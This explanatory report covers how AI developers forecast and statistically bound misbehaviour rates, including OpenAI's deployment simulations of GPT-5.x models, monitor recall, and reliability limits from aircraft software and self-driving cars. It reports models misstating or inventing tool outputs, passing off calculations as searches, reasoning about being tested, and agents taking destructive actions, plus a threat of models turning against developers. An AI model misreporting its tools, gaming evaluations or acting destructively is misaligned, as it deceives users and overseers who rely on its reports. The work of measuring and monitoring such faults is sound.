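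A well-calibrated forecaster who makes 20 independent forecasts, each with a 90% range, expects two misses and has five or more only about 4% of the time, so five misses would be good evidence of overconfidence. But a forecaster whose 90% ranges hold only 70% of the time would have four misses or fewer in almost a quarter of such sets of 20, and might escape notice. Higher confidence is even harder to check. Twenty successes out of twenty would not establish that 99% ranges are well calibrated, because ranges that hold only 90% of the time produce the same record in about one set in eight.

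Forecasts of 20 different faults in one release are also weaker evidence than 20 independent forecasts, because they rely on the same simulation and the same set of customers. If the customers change, many of the forecast ranges may be wrong at once. A developer that releases a few models a year will therefore need years to build up a convincing record.

Coverage alone is also easy to manipulate. A forecaster can get exactly 90% coverage by giving nine ranges from zero to 100% and one range that is sure to miss. Reviewers need to see the width of the ranges alongside the coverage.

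### Strength, confidence and scope

A claim is stronger the more outcomes it rules out. If the old rate was 40 per 100,000, a predicted range of 15 to 27 rules out more than a ceiling of 35, which in turn rules out more than the claim that the rate will fall. Anyone who accepts the range must also accept the ceiling and the fall, so the same evidence justifies at least as much confidence in the weaker claims. The four forms are only approximately in order of strength, however, because a ceiling of 500 is a predictive bound but doesn't establish whether the rate will fall from 40.

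Mastrandrea and colleagues distinguish confidence in a claim from its likelihood. Likelihood is a probability, so "very likely" means at least 90%. Confidence is a verbal grade, from "very low" to "very high", of how well the evidence supports the claim, based on the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts. Kandlikar and colleagues had argued against separating the two. In their example, a forecaster who gives a 99% chance of rain but has very low confidence in that figure only confuses people, and should make a weaker claim instead. The 2010 guidance partly addresses this objection by limiting probabilities for specific outcomes to findings with high or very high confidence. Dethier (2023) points out that, in practice, the panel's reports often attach a confidence grade to a likelihood, and in one case the grade is only "medium".

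The objection also applies to safety cases. Suppose a company calculates an upper limit of 35 misreports per 100,000 with 95% confidence, assuming that the replayed tasks resemble next year's. If a reviewer doubts that assumption, the 95% no longer describes how sure anyone should be about next year. The company can raise the limit to allow for the doubt, or state that the figure depends on the assumption and argue for that assumption separately. If the company instead added "medium confidence" to the original limit, readers would have to guess how far to raise it.

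Scope is the set of products, users, tools and dates that the claim covers. We can have a narrow bound for one product and know nothing about another. The ChatGPT forecasts by Williams and colleagues leave out business accounts, conversations with attached files, the Codex coding agent and traffic from outside software that calls the model directly, so they give no rate for a bank that connects the same model to its own systems.

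Extending the scope of a claim usually means weakening it. François Hemez, who led a validation team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argued in *The Myth of Science-based Predictive Modeling* (2004) that fitting past measurements closely conflicts with both tolerance of mistaken assumptions and confidence in predictions for untested settings. If a model fits the data as closely as possible, even a small mistake in its assumptions can make it less accurate than the fit suggested. A company that tunes its simulation until it exactly reproduces the last release's behaviour therefore has little basis for predicting a narrow range of behaviour for a product with different customers.

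### Chan's proposal to test the forecasters

A regulator reading these forecasts may also want to know how well the developer can predict its model's behaviour. Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), published by the research institute GovAI, proposes a way to check. The developer submits a model with its test results. The regulator then prepares new tests of the same general kind, perhaps with more varied inputs, and describes them in detail. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each test, working in a monitored environment where nobody can run the tests on the model. The regulator then compares the predictions with what the model does.

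If a developer gets only about half of the yes-or-no questions right, Chan takes this as evidence that it doesn't understand how its results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release until the predictions improve. But half is a fair standard only when the model succeeds about half the time. On tasks where it succeeds 90% of the time, anyone can score 90% by always answering yes. Chan also suggests a better standard, which is to compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size. Like the no-change guess, the control group's score shows how well a forecaster can do without special insight.

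Chan recognises that underestimating a model's capabilities may do more harm than overestimating them. But a regulator that punished underestimates more heavily would encourage developers to exaggerate. To counter this, Chan suggests that the regulator could grade developers' reasoning as well as their answers, or penalise developers that consistently overestimate.

Chan also raises objections to the idea itself. A developer that is unsure whether its results generalise could run more tests instead of making predictions. And if almost everyone predicts badly, the exam won't distinguish between developers.

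Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, had already made the more serious objection that skill at predicting testable behaviour may not transfer to the dangerous cases, because testers cannot stage those convincingly. One such case is a model that turns against its developers once it has a real opportunity. Hubinger added that a developer could predict well without understanding anything, by training a similar model and watching it. *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, a proposal from later in 2023, tried to close this loophole by requiring developers to predict the probabilities that their model assigns to the next word or word fragment after government-chosen prompts. Developers could use other AI systems to help only if they could predict those systems equally well.

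The loophole does little harm for common faults, because a company that accurately forecasts misreported tools by watching a similar model has a useful method even if it can't explain the result. The transfer problem is harder to avoid, because accurate forecasts of misreported tools don't show that the company can forecast destructive actions.

The closest trials so far have not involved a regulator. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts and scoring rules for GPT-5.4 and later compared the forecasts with real traffic, which is a more realistic test than a second set of evaluations. But OpenAI both made and scored the forecasts, and it revised them after the release, though before the team had looked at the outcomes.

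Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* is closer to Chan's exam. Entrants submit programs that estimate the probability that a given AI system will answer a benchmark question correctly, without running the system on that question. The benchmarks are hidden, and a program may see between 0 and 31 of the system's other answers on each one, so the organisers can measure how much evidence an accurate prediction needs. They grade the programs by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0, and a program that always predicts 0.5 gets 0.25. This suits questions that systems often get right and often get wrong, but a rare fault would barely change the score. If an agent misreports its tools in 30 of every 100,000 tasks, a program that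 predicted no misreports would score 0.0003.

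## Forecasts of common misbehaviour checked after release

Common misbehaviour is easier to forecast and score than rare misbehaviour, because two weeks of real traffic contain enough cases to measure a forecast's error. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with real traffic for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, using about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. Some of the forecasts were almost exact, and one was too low by a factor of 21.

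### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation uses conversations with a released model, Y, to forecast the behaviour of an unreleased model, X. It has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent traffic. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and delete the rest.
2. Model X writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
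3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions and count the cases. The share of simulated replies in category c, written r_c(X → Y), is their forecast of r_c(X), the rate after release.
5. If the company releases the model, the researchers apply the same grading instructions to real traffic and compare the two rates.

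The procedure regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it misses any behaviour that builds up as a user reacts to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies. Nine of the 20 categories mostly concern dishonest or otherwise misaligned conduct, such as inventing a tool's output. The other 11 concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouragement of delusions. Because the same grader counts both simulated and real cases, a close match between the two rates doesn't show that the grader is accurate. If it missed half the cases in both sets, the rates could still match, but each would be half the true rate.

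### Forecasts made around the launch of GPT-5.4

Three members of the team, Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll, had published work on the method, which they called "production evaluations", in December 2025. They reported two deceptive habits of GPT-5.1: asking for needless confirmation, and using the browser tool as a calculator. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, the method in this earlier work could predict whether a rate would rise very sharply, despite changes in traffic and in the processing software. OpenAI then piloted the method on GPT-5.4, mainly to check that nothing had become much worse.

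Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, apparently a day after the model's release, though they describe the registration as coming before it. The system card is dated 5 March, and their measurement window, set to open seven days after deployment, opened on 12 March. The timing hardly affects the test, because the traffic for scoring the forecasts did not exist yet.

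More importantly, the team later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, keeping the same categories, measurement window and statistical tests. The team did not look at the outcomes until 21 April, so the new forecasts are a fair test of the revised method, but they came too late to inform the release decision. For harassment, the system card's forecast was equivalent to 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies, and the revised forecast was 36.5. The observed rate was 63.4, so the revision made this forecast less accurate. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the predictions "pre-registered" and does not mention the revision.

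The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are weaker evidence because the team made them after those models were in use.

### Direction of change

Williams and colleagues tested trend claims by comparing the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts, which are real messages that drew bad replies from earlier models. These tests cover nine of the harmful-content categories, so across three changes of model there were 27 cases in which to predict whether the rate would rise or fall. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the tests on difficult prompts did so in 7.

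The difficult prompts can mislead, as they did for help with violent crime. GPT-5.1 failed 4.1% of the prompts in this category, up from 1.8% for GPT-5, but in real use the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The simulation had predicted a fall from 26.1 to 14.3.

The score of 12 to 7 somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Only 4 of the 13 changes are for GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted all four correctly while the difficult prompts predicted two. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses are ties on extremist content, where every model had passed every test prompt, so the test could not register a change. Without these ties, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and the difficult prompts on 7. Always predicting an increase would have been right on 8 of the 13 changes, one more than the difficult prompts.

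Where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts were right in 9, little better than chance. But such small changes seldom matter for a release decision. Across all 20 categories, including those without a difficult-prompt test, the simulation was right for 84% of the larger changes.

### How close the rates were

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in accuracy. These are some of them, per 100,000 replies:

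| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Lying about tools" means misstating a tool's output or inventing one. The simulation correctly forecast that this would become three times as common. Its forecast for calculator hacking, which means passing off browser calculations as searches, was 21 times too low. Both are forms of dishonesty about tools, like the invented agent's misreporting, so a good forecast for one form did not guarantee a good forecast for another.

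Across the 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

These figures are less impressive when compared with the no-change guess. Some faults are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change guess, which reuses GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

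Fifteen of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of two of the observed rate. The other five were all too low, which is also a concern, because a company that relied on them would have found those faults more than twice as common as it expected.

### The comparison with simpler forecasts

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would have a higher average log-likelihood than the no-change guess. To test it, they took the difference between the two methods' log-likelihoods in each category and recalculated the average difference with every possible combination of reversed signs. The p-value is the share of combinations in which the average favours the simulation at least as much as it does in the real results, so a small p-value is evidence that the simulation is better.

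| Version | Against no change | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Revised forecasts, errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change guess look much worse than it was. With the right number, the guess scored slightly better than the simulation on average. The team also fixed a programming error in how it converted the difficult-prompt results into rates, which made that method more accurate. The simulation still did better than the difficult-prompt method, with a p-value just under the usual limit of 0.05, but the team no longer calls this result confirmatory. Even an honest correction is a choice made with the results in view, which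 registering an analysis is partly meant to prevent.

A few common faults largely decided how the simulation compared with a forecast of no change, because the log-likelihood gives common faults the most weight. The simulation did much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored almost the same. If each category counts equally, the simulation did better in 11 of 20.

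Williams and colleagues explain the result partly by the similarity of GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.2. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. However, a company deciding on a release can only see how far the simulation's forecast differs from the previous model's observed rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by at least a factor of 1.5 in eight categories. The forecast was closer to the real rate in four of these, and GPT-5.2's rate was closer in the other four, which included fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

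A constant bias in the simulation explains some of these false alarms. When the team replayed conversations with GPT-5.2 itself, the simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 56.0. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, which looks like a large fall from 56.0 but is almost no change from 37.6. Applying the simulated change to GPT-5.2's observed rate would have given a forecast of about 54, much closer to the observed 63.4. The same correction would have made the forecast for help with non-violent crime worse, moving it from 12.0 to about 8 when the observed rate was 11.4.

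### The claim that nothing new exceeded 3 in 100,000

Williams and colleagues also registered the hypothesis that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new type, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

The threshold comes from a calculation about sampling. The team assumed that the audit would recognise any new type with at least ten cases in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. It allowed a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. The threshold is the smallest rate θ for which

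P(Binomial(N, θ) < 10) ≤ 0.05 / 10

where N is the number of conversations. For 700,000 conversations, θ is 2.86 per 100,000. At that rate, a sample contains 20 cases on average and fewer than ten only about once in 200 samples.

The calculation accounts for chance in sampling but not for the audit failing to recognise misbehaviour in the sampled conversations. If the audit had only an 80% chance of recognising a new type with ten or more cases, it would miss one in five such types, however many conversations the team sampled. There is little evidence that the audit has perfect recall. In a retrospective test, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that fault was relatively common, and the paper describes the result as "limited positive evidence".

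OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more demanding test of a different monitor, which checks the company's internal coding agents and rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI took known cases of severity 3 and removed the description of that kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the cases 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they could miss an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour even if the monitor flagged it. OpenAI was adding further stages to catch such cases.

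The bound on new types also relies on real traffic, so OpenAI could not have used it to justify the release. Before launch, a company has to audit simulated replies and assume that a new fault will be about as common in them as in real use. That assumption failed for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. If it had been a new fault, its simulated rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would have been below the threshold, while its real rate was more than ten times the threshold.

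### Where the errors came from

A replay can mislead because its software and tools differ from the real product's, or because people have different conversations with the new model. Once GPT-5.4 was public, Williams and colleagues could separate these two effects by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's.

- **Environment:** They compared r(5.4 → 5.4) with r(5.4), the observed rate. The model and the traffic are the same in both, so the difference comes from the replay environment.
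- **Traffic:** They compared r(5.4 → 5.2) with r(5.4 → 5.4). The model and the environment are the same, so the difference comes from the change in conversations.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated replies with different software from the real product, which it has since fixed. The two effects can also partly cancel each other out, so a forecast may be accurate despite both.

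This is encouraging for the method because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the worst traffic error of 2.5 applies to a move from one chat model to a similar one, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence about a model with substantially new abilities or tools.

For many categories, rates also varied more between weeks of a single model's deployment than between successive models. Some of this variation may be due to OpenAI's own changes, such as updates to the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. The team had drawn its prefixes from a long period to get broad coverage, but now thinks the most recent traffic might have been better.

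### Replaying an agent's work

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their behaviour depends on files, websites and services that change. A company can't let an unreleased agent act on live systems to find out whether it will damage them. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to imitate the agent's tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

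The imitator worked much better when given the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. The record let it return the same answer to the same command and reproduce failures such as a lost connection.

To measure realism, the team showed a separate judge model, based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had it pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation was produced without any of the extra help, and 49.5% of the time with all of it. Random guessing would give 50%. The team had improved the imitator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the judge was not weak, but a different judge might still detect differences that this one missed.

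A realistic simulation can still give the wrong rates of misbehaviour. A single unrealistic error message could change what an agent does in one task out of 10,000 without affecting the realism score. The better check is to replay GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 and compare the simulated rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. According to OpenAI, these agreed "just about, within error bars".

OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5, replaying tasks from internal use. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, mostly in minor ways. OpenAI reports that severity 3 misbehaviour occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models and that severity 4 misbehaviour never occurred. The company treats these results as a signal about its internal use of the agent, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ.

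### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their conversations published. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

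Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI traffic. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but far from reliable. These are fairly good results, given that the conversations were at least a year old and came from users of much weaker models. The results may be worse for other companies' models, because WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI models.

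Outsiders also can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The graders had used it to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside auditor could therefore check a developer's figures, but only roughly.

### Whether the model could tell

Replayed conversations also give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and tasks and had it label each as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, including coding benchmarks and tests for deception, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Many were obviously tests because of their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

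The team also searched the chain of thought for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how overseers will grade or monitor the model. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in between 0.84% and 76% of conventional tests. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of the alignment tests. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

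This removes one reason to distrust the forecasts, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from the new model's predecessor, and the new model might detect that they are not its own.

### Later system cards and work outside OpenAI

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but could not check those for GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the simulation had changed so much since April that comparing the old estimates with the real rates would not be fair. OpenAI promises to prioritise such checks in future.

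In April, OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of its next models. But OpenAI also simulated both models for the July card and found no significant difference in harassment between them, so most of the apparent improvement seems to come from the new measurement procedure. A developer that wants to build up a record has to keep running the old procedure or apply the new one to the old data.

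The GPT-5.6 card relies mainly on trend claims. It compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that biases common to both cancel out. Only two changes were statistically significant. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, and bad replies about mental health fell by roughly 40%. OpenAI used a lenient significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so about one comparison in ten could look significant even if nothing had changed. The simulation had improved, with a median error of a factor of 1.2 when it replayed GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5.

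OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar claim about agents. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI separately describes a long-running model whose internal use it paused after incidents. The company says that it built tests from the failures it had observed, and that better performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is evidence that conventional tests built from real failures can also predict trends.

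Other companies use simulation for more modest purposes. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a system for testing customer-service agents before they serve customers. It could run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Tools that would change anything returned artificial responses, so the simulation did not test their side effects. In the paper, simulation supports development decisions, while deployment decisions depend on results with real customers. On prostep ivip's scale, this use is closer to Level 2 than to Level 4, because a live test still follows.

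### What a developer could claim for its own agent

Deployment simulation is best supported for predicting the direction of a large change in a common fault of a chat model. Suppose the company in the invented example replays its old agent's tasks with both agents and finds that the new one misreports tools three times as often. OpenAI's record of forecasts gives the company good reason to investigate before release. If the simulated rate rises by only 10%, the company has learned little about whether the rate will rise or fall in deployment.

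A company can also reasonably estimate a rate if it states a wide tolerance. A tolerance of a factor of two would have covered 15 of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, and a factor of four would have covered 19. A forecast of 20 misreports per 100,000 tasks would mean "probably between 10 and 40", with 80 as a more cautious upper figure. The company should also report its old agent's rate, which may be just as good a guide.

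The wider range covers 19 of the 20 forecasts, but it should not be called a 95% bound, because the forecasts are not independent and the range comes from their own errors. The one forecast outside the range concerned a tool and was wrong by a factor of 21. To defend a stated confidence, the company would need to repeat the same procedure over several more releases. It would also need to compare forecasts with real use by its own customers, because the published comparisons for agents concern use by OpenAI's employees.

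The company can't use this method to estimate a rate of destructive actions near the limit it has decided to tolerate. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a message is roughly equivalent to a task, that rate is 600 times the company's limit.

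## What a run of tests without failure can prove

Even when a fault is too rare to appear in testing, the company can use the number of tasks the agent has completed without it to put an upper bound on the fault's rate. Halving that bound takes twice as many fault-free tests, so a very low bound requires an enormous number.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent takes a destructive action in a share r of its tasks, and the tasks are independent. The probability that n tasks in a row are clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. The ceiling at 95% confidence is the rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

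(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small r the logarithm of 1 − r is almost exactly −r. So nr ≈ 3, and the ceiling is

r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 50% it becomes 0.7.

If the company runs one million test tasks and sees no destructive action, the ceiling is 3 in a million. At 120 million tasks a year, that result is compatible with up to 360 destructive actions a year, and the company tolerates only one. To lower the ceiling to one a year, it would need to run 360 million test tasks without a destructive action, which is as many tasks as all its customers run in three years.

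A run of tests without failure can support an upper bound on the failure rate, but that bound is not an estimate of the rate. After a million tasks without a failure, the true rate may be zero or one in a million, because an agent that fails once per million tasks on average still has a 37% chance of completing a million without failing.

An agent that only just meets the limit will usually fail this test. If it averages one destructive action a year, it has a 5% chance of getting through three years without one. To have a 90% chance of passing, it has to average about one in 28 years. With one failure in n tasks, the ceiling is about 4.7/n, so the company could still support its claim with roughly 570 million tasks in total, as long as it left the agent unchanged.

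OpenAI's threshold of about 3 in 100,000 for new misbehaviour in ChatGPT comes from the same kind of calculation, with ten cases instead of one.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats every test as independent. Suppose the company writes 1,000 scenarios and runs each of them 1,000 times. If the scenario alone determines whether the agent deletes something, the million runs count as only 1,000 tests, and the ceiling is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million. In practice an agent's behaviour varies somewhat between runs of the same scenario, so the true ceiling lies between these two figures.

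The tests also have to reflect the conditions of use. Suppose destructive actions can happen only when the agent has administrator access to a database, and that 1% of real tasks but only 0.1% of test tasks involve such access. A million tests without a failure then include 1,000 of these tasks, so the ceiling on their failure rate is 3 in 1,000. These tasks make up 1% of real use, so the overall ceiling is 30 in a million, ten times what the simple formula gives. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that people speak of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in one environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, a random sample of real use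 is hard to obtain even for a claim as modest as one failure in 1,000.

A clean run is evidence about the version that produced it. If the company replaces its agent every three months, each version handles 30 million tasks. Even if all of them are clean, the ceiling for that version is one destructive action in 10 million tasks, or 12 a year. The company can add up the clean tasks of successive versions only if it can argue that no update made the agent worse. Littlewood and Strigini were pessimistic about this argument even for small repairs to ordinary software. A bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and they saw no way to become confident in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure.

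Finally, someone or something has to notice the failures. If a monitor catches only half of the destructive actions, the company sees them at a rate of r/2. The clean run limits r/2 to 3/n, so r itself can be as high as 6/n. More generally, with a detection rate d, the ceiling is

r ≈ 3/(dn)

At a detection rate of one half, a million clean tests cannot rule out 720 destructive actions a year, and the company needs 720 million clean tasks, or six years of use, to support its claim. The company also has to know the detection rate, d. It could estimate d by planting destructive actions in the logs and counting how many the monitor finds, but it can only plant kinds that somebody has thought of. For a kind that the monitor never recognises, d is zero, and no number of clean tests can set an upper bound on how often it occurs.

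False alarms are a practical problem at this scale. A monitor that wrongly flags one task in 100,000 will raise 3,600 false alarms in 360 million tasks, and staff must rule out every one before the company can report a run without failure.

These errors multiply, so when the tests have both the shortage of administrator tasks and the monitor that misses half the failures, a million clean tests support a ceiling of 60 in a million, or 7,200 destructive actions a year.

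### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Engineers worked through this problem for aircraft software more than thirty years ago. Critical systems on civil airliners had to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a single system has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

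They asked what an observer who knows nothing else about a program should expect after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. On their way of representing complete ignorance, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. To have the same chance over a billion further hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure. Bloomfield and Rushby put that at about 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

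Finding and repairing faults during testing doesn't close the gap. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose by a factor of only 3.6. Testing tends to reveal the frequent faults early, so the remaining faults are harder to find and repairing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

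Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached the same conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for its first failure is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. For each of six experimental programs, they also fitted a curve to the failure rate as its developers fixed bugs one by one, and extended the curve to the required rate. One program's curve reached that rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

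Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a month in service and testing each one takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing can replace the million years. They thought few real systems would qualify, because systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one.

An AI agent comes closer to this exception than an aircraft does. The company can run thousands of identical copies of the agent at once, without waiting for customers to think of tasks. If a simulated task costs 10 cents (an invented figure), 360 million of them cost $36 million, which a large AI company could afford. The number of tests may therefore not be the obstacle.

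But when tests are easy to run, the other assumptions matter more. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier argument and agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that doubts about the test environment, and about how a test is judged to have passed, then matter more than the number of tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something about the company's simulated databases stops the agent from ever behaving destructively there. Without other evidence, no number of clean simulated tasks can justify 95% confidence about real ones.

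In the same article they corrected readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, how much evidence people can collect about it, and how well they understand systems of that type.

### Self-driving cars

The best-documented attempt to build a failure-free record on this scale involves self-driving cars. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far these cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

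That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance for two more ambitious claims:

- To estimate a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%, the fleet would need about 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe 96 deaths.
- To show that the cars were safer than people, when their true death rate was 20% lower, it would need about 5 billion miles. Even then the test would have only a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

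Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without either would be enough for a comparison with human rates. A member of a system-safety mailing list calculated from these figures that a year of driving by 100 cars would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

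In 2016 Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The crash counts below are calculated from its published rates and reductions. The last column gives their precision by Kalra and Paddock's formula, 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of crashes.

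| Worst outcome of the crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Waymo crashes, approximately | Precision of Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 183 | within 14% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 80 | within 22% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 3 | too few crashes to say |

Waymo now has enough miles to estimate its rates of injury crashes and airbag deployments within a fairly narrow range. For serious-injury crashes, it has enough miles to set an upper limit on the rate but not to estimate it closely. With three such crashes, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate.

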